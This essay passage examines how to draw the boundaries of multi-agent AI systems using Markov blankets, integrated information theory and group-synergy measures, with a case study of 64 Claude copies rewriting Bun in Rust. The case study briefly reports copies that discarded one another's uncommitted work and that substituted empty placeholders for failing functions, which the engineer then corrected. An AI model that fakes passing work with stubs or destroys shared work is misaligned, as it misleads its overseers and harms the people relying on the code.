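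The measure also depends on which histories we consider possible. A supervisor who has permission to edit every file but never uses it adds nothing to the infiltration. A security engineer would draw the boundary by what the permissions allow, and might reasonably count the supervisor as inside it.

Scott Garrabrant, commenting on the post, agreed with much of it but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides or neither may control some of it. Critch suggested sorting the boundary's features by their Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit for a joint result. A to-do list that the coordinator and the supervisor both edit would then count as active or passive depending on which of them controls it more. If they control it almost equally, a small change in their habits would move the list from one part to the other without moving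 the boundary.

Low leakage can't single out one boundary for the five agents, because all 127 groups have no infiltration or exfiltration if the agents keep to their channels. Critch's definition of a living system could single one out, because it also requires the boundary and the inside to carry out together a decision-making process that maintains the system's defining features, including the boundary itself. Two workers who never interact directly share no such process. A coordinator that restarts crashed workers gives the whole team at least part of such a process.

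Critch makes this precise by measuring how well a decision rule that takes only the system's own state as input describes the system's behaviour over a period of time. The rule fits well if its total error is small, which is again a matter of degree. The fit also depends on which rules the modeller considers.

### Sixty-four coding agents and one engineer

A large software project in 2026 shows how these options work outside a toy example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's language model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account.

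The original had 535,496 lines of code. Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one copy of Claude did a piece of work, two or more others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once, 16 in each of four workflows. Each workflow had its own working copy of the code. All of them followed a table of rules for managing memory and a guide that Claude had compiled from a three-hour conversation with Sumner. Sumner watched the workflows, read their output and had Claude edit the loops when something went wrong. By the end, the code passed Bun's whole test suite, though Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all now fixed.

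The blanket around a single copy of Claude is the clearest in the project. A copy reviewing code saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, so the changes and its instructions screened it off from that reasoning. Sumner separated reviewers from authors on purpose, because a copy that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted. But the authors and reviewers had the same weights, so they could share a blind spot from training. The separation works only for errors that come from what a copy has read or written.

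The boundaries between copies were less secure at first. About two minutes into the first full run, one copy set aside all the uncommitted changes in the folder they shared, another brought changes back, and then a command was run that discards uncommitted work. Sumner then had the workflow forbid such commands. Whether this was a leak depends on whether a copy's unfinished files count as part of it. If they do, another copy reached inside and changed them, which is infiltration. If the files belong to a shared store outside the copy, it merely received different inputs, which is ordinary communication.

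Some influences bypassed the files. One slow search command froze the machine's disk for minutes, which held up every copy that needed it. Later, Sumner limited each process's memory and computing time because tests were using too many resources, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. A blanket that lists only messages and files would miss these influences, so a modeller who cares about timing has to add the state of the disk.

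The members also changed constantly, as copies finished their tasks and others started. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski doubts that a Markov blanket can follow a moving entity, because the blanket is a fixed set of variables. A workflow that outlasts its members raises a similar problem. One could define its blanket by roles, such as author and reviewer, but Nave's reply about cell membranes applies to that too.

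The blanket test's answer for Sumner's project depends on which version of the test we use:

- Over complete histories, every candidate passes, from a single copy to the 64 copies with Sumner, and so does a group of one reviewer from each workflow.
- At a single instant, almost every candidate fails, because Sumner and the copies remember conversations and drafts that the current files no longer contain.
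- If we choose the boundary that leaks least, the single copy probably wins, since it exchanges only text with everything else. But no single copy translated Bun, and many of them lasted only as long as a small task.
- If we prefer the simplest accurate description, a whole workflow may win, because Sumner can state its loop in a few lines of code. A record of every word that each copy produced might favour the single copies again.

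Critch's requirement of self-maintenance is the most plausible reason to draw a larger boundary, one that includes Sumner. When copies of Claude began substituting empty placeholders for functions that failed to compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions, and the copies stopped doing it within a few hours. The workflows kept going as they did because of his repairs, but they also depended on the computers that ran the language model and on Anthropic's decision to pay for work that would have cost about $165,000 at its public prices. If whatever keeps the loops running belongs to the system, the boundary has to enclose Anthropic too.

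## Maximal integration applied to computers and teams of AI agents

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a different kind of answer for Sumner's 64 copies of Claude because it scores sets of physical units, not programs, by how the units affect one another. In a computer, the units might be transistors or logic gates. A program is a pattern in what they do, so it enters the calculation only through the units' states.

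To apply IIT to the team of five AI agents, we therefore have to look at the machines that run them. Servers usually process requests in batches, so one chip may be computing the next word for the coordinator, a worker and an unrelated user at the same time, using a single stored copy of the weights. An agent's next request may go to a different server. The hardware that runs one agent therefore changes over time and overlaps with the hardware that runs the others.

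### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a small system with a computer that simulates it perfectly. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the design. The system to be simulated, called the target, has four units, P, Q, R and S, each on or off. The computer has 117 units and works as follows:

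1. Four data registers (small memory units) hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, a table of which state follows each of the target's 16 possible states.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, uses the current state to find the next one in the table.
4. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets the data registers take it over.

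The cycle takes eight updates. The computer then passes through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

The four target units form a single complex, with a high Φ for so small a system. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. This is partly because an ordinary clock drives the rest of a computer but takes no input from it, so any larger set that includes the clock lacks the two-way influence that a positive φs requires. The rest of the computer doesn't form a single complex either, because the registers affect one another only through a few central units, which Marshall and colleagues call bottlenecks. The bottlenecks also allowed shortcuts without which the calculation would be impossible for 117 units.

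Findlay and colleagues then gave the computer a different target, four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the computer's complexes stayed much the same. So systems that do the same thing can have different causal structures, and reprogramming a computer can leave its structure nearly unchanged. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, perhaps even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already claimed that such a computer "would experience next to nothing".

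### Why a coarser description does not help

One might reply that individual gates are the wrong units for finding a simulated system. We could instead count each data register as a unit and every eight updates as one step. If we hold the program fixed, the four registers then have the same transition probabilities as P, Q, R and S, so the formulas would give them the same score.

IIT 4.0 does not allow this description, because it requires a larger unit to be integrated itself. Marshall and colleagues say that the computer's genuine units don't match the roles that matter for the simulation, and that the bottlenecks remain at coarser grains. They defend the requirement by arguing that a whole with causal power over itself cannot consist of components that lack such power.

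Much of the case against conscious computers depends on this requirement. Without it, every running simulation of an integrated system would contain a copy of that system, and software agents might qualify as units too. Someone who accepts IIT's view of consciousness has a reason to keep the requirement, but McQueen and Tsuchiya would need a different reason because they want a rule for composition that is neutral about consciousness.

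Tononi and Boly overstate the case when they say that IIT's postulates can already "prove" that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they did everything we do. Marshall and colleagues argue that one can enlarge their computer indefinitely without changing the result, but they limit this claim to von Neumann designs, in which a central processor works through instructions and data held in memory. The chips that run language models do much more in parallel, but they also fetch instructions and data from memory, so the result may well apply to them. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system.

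### One-way networks and text that loops back

A shorter argument against a language model being integrated is that it is feedforward. To compute the probabilities for one word, the model passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which affects only later ones. Because nothing feeds back, a purely feedforward network like this has a φs of zero, whatever its size.

A network's behaviour does not show whether it is feedforward. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* notes that a feedforward system can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any recurrent system (one with loops) whose states are discrete. For example, ten layers of four units can copy ten steps of a four-unit recurrent network, with each layer representing the recurrent network's state at one step.

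But a language model that writes a paragraph runs many times. It adds each new word to its text and reads the text again before choosing the next, so earlier outputs affect later ones. The five agents also form a wider loop, since the workers read files that the coordinator writes and the coordinator reads theirs. If we drew the agents and the store as a network, it would pass the test on which a single run of the model scores zero.

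Passing that test doesn't make the score high. By the formulas of IIT 4.0, a ring of units in which each copies the one before it has a φs of 2 ibits whether it has two units or a million, because its weakest division breaks only two links. A long ring therefore scores no higher than a pair of gates that keep each other's state fixed, which is how one common type of memory stores a single bit.

Neither the one-way diagram nor the loop describes a chip. The circuits that compute the first layer of a language model also compute the second, so even a single run uses hardware with loops. The 117-unit computer also has a loop, from the data registers through the multiplexer and buffers back to the registers, but its score as a whole is still zero.

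### Where the boundaries fall in the five-agent team

If the result for the small computer carries over to servers, the hardware that runs the five agents contains an enormous number of tiny complexes, spread across the processors, the disks that hold the file store and the network equipment. None of them has to match an agent, the store or the team. When the company moves the agents to another data centre, the team carries on with its work, but the complexes are all different. When the team disbands, the chips take on other work and their complexes stay much the same.

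IIT also needs no arbitrary cut-off in the series where the agents use the store less and less often, because by its criteria the team is not a complex even at the start.

The reason is different for McQueen and Tsuchiya's class of students, which is ruled out as a unified system because a student's brain is more integrated than the class. The AI team is not ruled out by its members. The hardware behind one agent, like the hardware behind all five, breaks up into much smaller sets of units that are more integrated than the whole. Tononi and Boly's argument that groups of people are not conscious assumes that each person is. It therefore gives no reason to deny that a team of unconscious agents could be conscious, and denying that requires examining the hardware.

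The part clause in McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule does not apply to the agents, because an agent's hardware is not inside a complex. Under their rule, the agents and the computer probably do not exist as objects.

### Treating each agent as a unit

We could depart from IIT and apply its formulas to agents as if they were basic units. For example, a team could have one coordinator and four workers, each either following the plan or not. At every step, each worker copies the coordinator's previous state, with a fixed error rate. The coordinator follows the plan only if all four workers did so at the previous step. In the current state, all five are following it.

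| Workers' error rates | Score for all five (ibits) | Score for the coordinator and the most reliable worker | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each | 3.79 | 0.98 | all five |
| 1.00%, 1.01%, 1.02%, 1.03% | 0.95 | 0.98 | the coordinator and the most reliable worker |

With equal error rates, several divisions of the team tie as the weakest, and IIT's rule for ties keeps the score high. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between the rates breaks the tie, and the weakest division then cuts off only the least reliable worker. Three workers drop out of the system, although the team behaves almost exactly as before. The boundary is exact in both rows, but few people would accept that it marks where the team ends.

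Real agents also have far too many states for such a table, because an agent's state includes all the text it has read. Researchers who study integration in groups therefore record much simpler data and estimate a substitute for integrated information.

### Integration in groups of people and machines

*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017) applies measures of integrated information to three kinds of group. These measures estimate how much better a group's present activity predicts its next activity when the group is treated as a whole than when its parts are treated separately.

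| Group | What they recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 teams of four people doing puzzles, memory tasks and brainstorming | Who was speaking, or who sent each chat message | Correlation with team performance of 0.40 face to face and 0.35 by chat |
| Editors of 999 important Wikipedia articles | Who made each edit in the 30, 60 or 90 days before a change in quality rating | Rank correlation with quality of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.13 |
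| Machines on an internet backbone, usually 100 at a time, over six years | Which machines sent data in each tenth of a second | The measure rose over time |

Team performance is a single score for how well a team did across all the tasks, much like an intelligence test score. With both kinds of team combined, its correlation with the measure was 0.37, so the measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in team performance. The Wikipedia result is weaker. Article quality was still related to the measure after Engel and Malone controlled for the number of editors and edits, but in that analysis the best class of article did not score reliably higher than the worst.

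Engel and Malone's measure can also be negative, unlike φs. In the chat teams, only one person counted as active at a time. If four people take turns in a strict rotation, the last writer determines the next, and the formula they used for these teams gives about −0.12 bits. The result is negative because the two parts of the team carry some of the same information, which the formula subtracts twice.

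In each study, Engel and Malone chose the group's members before calculating anything. They searched for the time delay that gave the highest average score, which was about two seconds for conversation. They did not search for the highest-scoring set of members, so they never compared a team's score with that of three of its members or of one member's brain. On the internet data, the formula at first failed or gave an impossible value in two-thirds of cases. They then dropped the 5% of machines whose activity varied least and tried again, so the formula's limits partly determined which machines were in the group.

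### Synergy among language-model agents

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests groups of ten agents in a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better by taking different roles.

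One of Riedl's tests subtracts what each agent reveals about the group's next error from what the group's present error reveals about it:

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

V is the difference between the total and the target, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, a prime marks the next round, and I is mutual information. A positive S means that the total provides more information about its own future than the sum of what the agents' guesses provide separately. Riedl compares these scores with scores from data shuffled to remove any real coordination.

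Groups with plain instructions showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. Also telling them to consider one another's thinking made those differences complementary. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) stresses that neither synergy nor redundancy (shared information, which here reflects alignment on the goal) was enough on its own to predict success. Groups did better when they had both.

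Riedl describes the change as one from "mere aggregates to higher-order collectives", which is a reasonable name for a difference in how groups coordinate. But the difference comes from adding a sentence to the agents' instructions, which doesn't require rewiring the servers. Riedl's measures are based on what the agents do, so they can detect a change that IIT's measure would probably not detect at all.

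Riedl's results don't show where the collective ends. Riedl fixed the membership at ten and took the median score over pairs or groups of three, without testing whether nine agents would make a better unit. The membership also leaves out the program that adds up the guesses and announces the result, although the agents affect one another only through it. If we treat agents as units and follow IIT's formulas step by step, any set of agents that excludes this program scores zero. A set containing the coordinator and workers but not their file store also scores zero, if they have no other channel.

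A researcher could use such measures to search for the set of agents with the highest score, since ten agents form few enough sets to try them all. But estimates from limited data are biased upwards, and Riedl notes that the bias grows with the number of variables. If agents chose high or low by tossing fair coins for 50 rounds, an uncorrected estimate of the information their choices carry about an unrelated coin toss would average about 0.04 bits for two agents and 0.10 bits for three. The search would therefore favour larger groups even when there was nothing to find. Riedl's corrections and shuffled comparisons help establish that a given group has some synergy, which is easier than ranking groups of different sizes. Marshall and colleagues note that nobody has systematically checked the common substitutes for integrated information against φs itself.

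### A team with a human supervisor

Under IIT, the main complex in the human supervisor's cortex is the only part of the team likely to score very highly. She reads the store and messages the coordinator, so a set containing her brain and the servers includes a loop and need not score zero. But the loop passes through her eyes, fingers, a screen and a keyboard, which carry very little information compared with the connections inside her brain. By IIT's estimate, the complex in her cortex scores much higher than the larger set.

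Under integrated information theory (IIT), a team of one woman and five AI agents is not a unified system, because her cortex rules out any larger system that includes it. Her cortex doesn't affect whether the servers running the agents form a system of their own, because the servers don't overlap with her brain. If engineers built the five agents into hardware with high integrated information, there would be two large complexes under IIT, one in her head and one in the machine, however closely she and the agents worked together.

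Treating people and agents as units gives a different result. If we add the supervisor to the example as a fifth follower of the coordinator, with an error rate of 0.5%, she and the coordinator together score 0.99 ibits. This is more than any other set, and it leaves out the four workers. The resulting boundary includes both a person and a program, which IIT's own search would rule out. We get it only because we counted her as one unit with two states, which left her brain out of the comparison.

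### The functionalist objection

Many people will think that IIT is wrong to define the team by its hardware. The five agents seem to be a team because one assigns tasks, the others report back and all of them rely on the same files. None of this changes when the company buys new servers. Functionalists take a similar view of minds. They think a mental state is defined by what it does, such as how it responds to inputs and leads to other states and to action. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever machine carries it out.

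IIT's defenders accept the conflict. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that, on IIT, two systems may share their inputs and outputs, and even pass through the same states as wholes, yet differ in integrated information. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is a matter of being rather than doing. It gives the example of a silicon brain, which would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as the parts of a natural brain do. IIT therefore does not favour living tissue. It agrees with functionalists that organisation matters, but holds that the relevant organisation is the pattern of influence among physical units, whereas computational functionalists hold that it is the pattern of the computation.

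In a thought experiment that David Chalmers made famous, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with tiny chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. A functionalist expects her experience to stay the same, but on IIT that depends on the inside of each chip. If the chips are miniature digital computers, each probably breaks up into smaller complexes and so doesn't count as a single unit. The person's main complex could then break up too, even though the chips are connected in the same way as her neurons were.

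The best-known form of the objection concerns evidence. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that because a feedforward system can match the behaviour of any recurrent one, no behavioural experiment could show that only the recurrent one is conscious. They concluded that theories like IIT are either wrong or untestable. Tononi and Boly reply that this argument assumes what is in dispute, because only a functionalist has to treat systems that behave alike as equally conscious. They think we should test the theory on ourselves, where we know there is experience, and then extend it to other systems by inference.

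This reply protects IIT from the charge of contradiction, but it leaves a gap in the evidence, because tests on people depend on their reports and a feedforward duplicate would give the same reports. The reply also works only for claims about consciousness. McQueen and Tsuchiya's claim is about composition, so they cannot say that we know from our own case what it is to be a whole. They still need to answer the functionalist's question of why the wiring of the chips should settle whether there is a team.

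Functionalists face a separate difficulty, because a computation has no single natural boundary. Sumner's rewrite can be accurately described as one project, four workflows or 64 copies of Claude. A functionalist can say that each is a real pattern of organisation, but then has to explain why only one of them marks the boundary of a system.

Designers could build hardware that brings the two views closer. Marshall and colleagues propose analysing neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous systems and lack the central bottlenecks of ordinary computers. They expect that such a chip might have little integrated information, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or a rich structure that matches that system. Suppose two companies ran the same five agents with the same files and messages, one on ordinary servers and the other on neuromorphic chips of the last kind.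 Under IIT, there could be one large system in the second company and only tiny ones in the first, even though a reader could not tell the companies apart from their logs.
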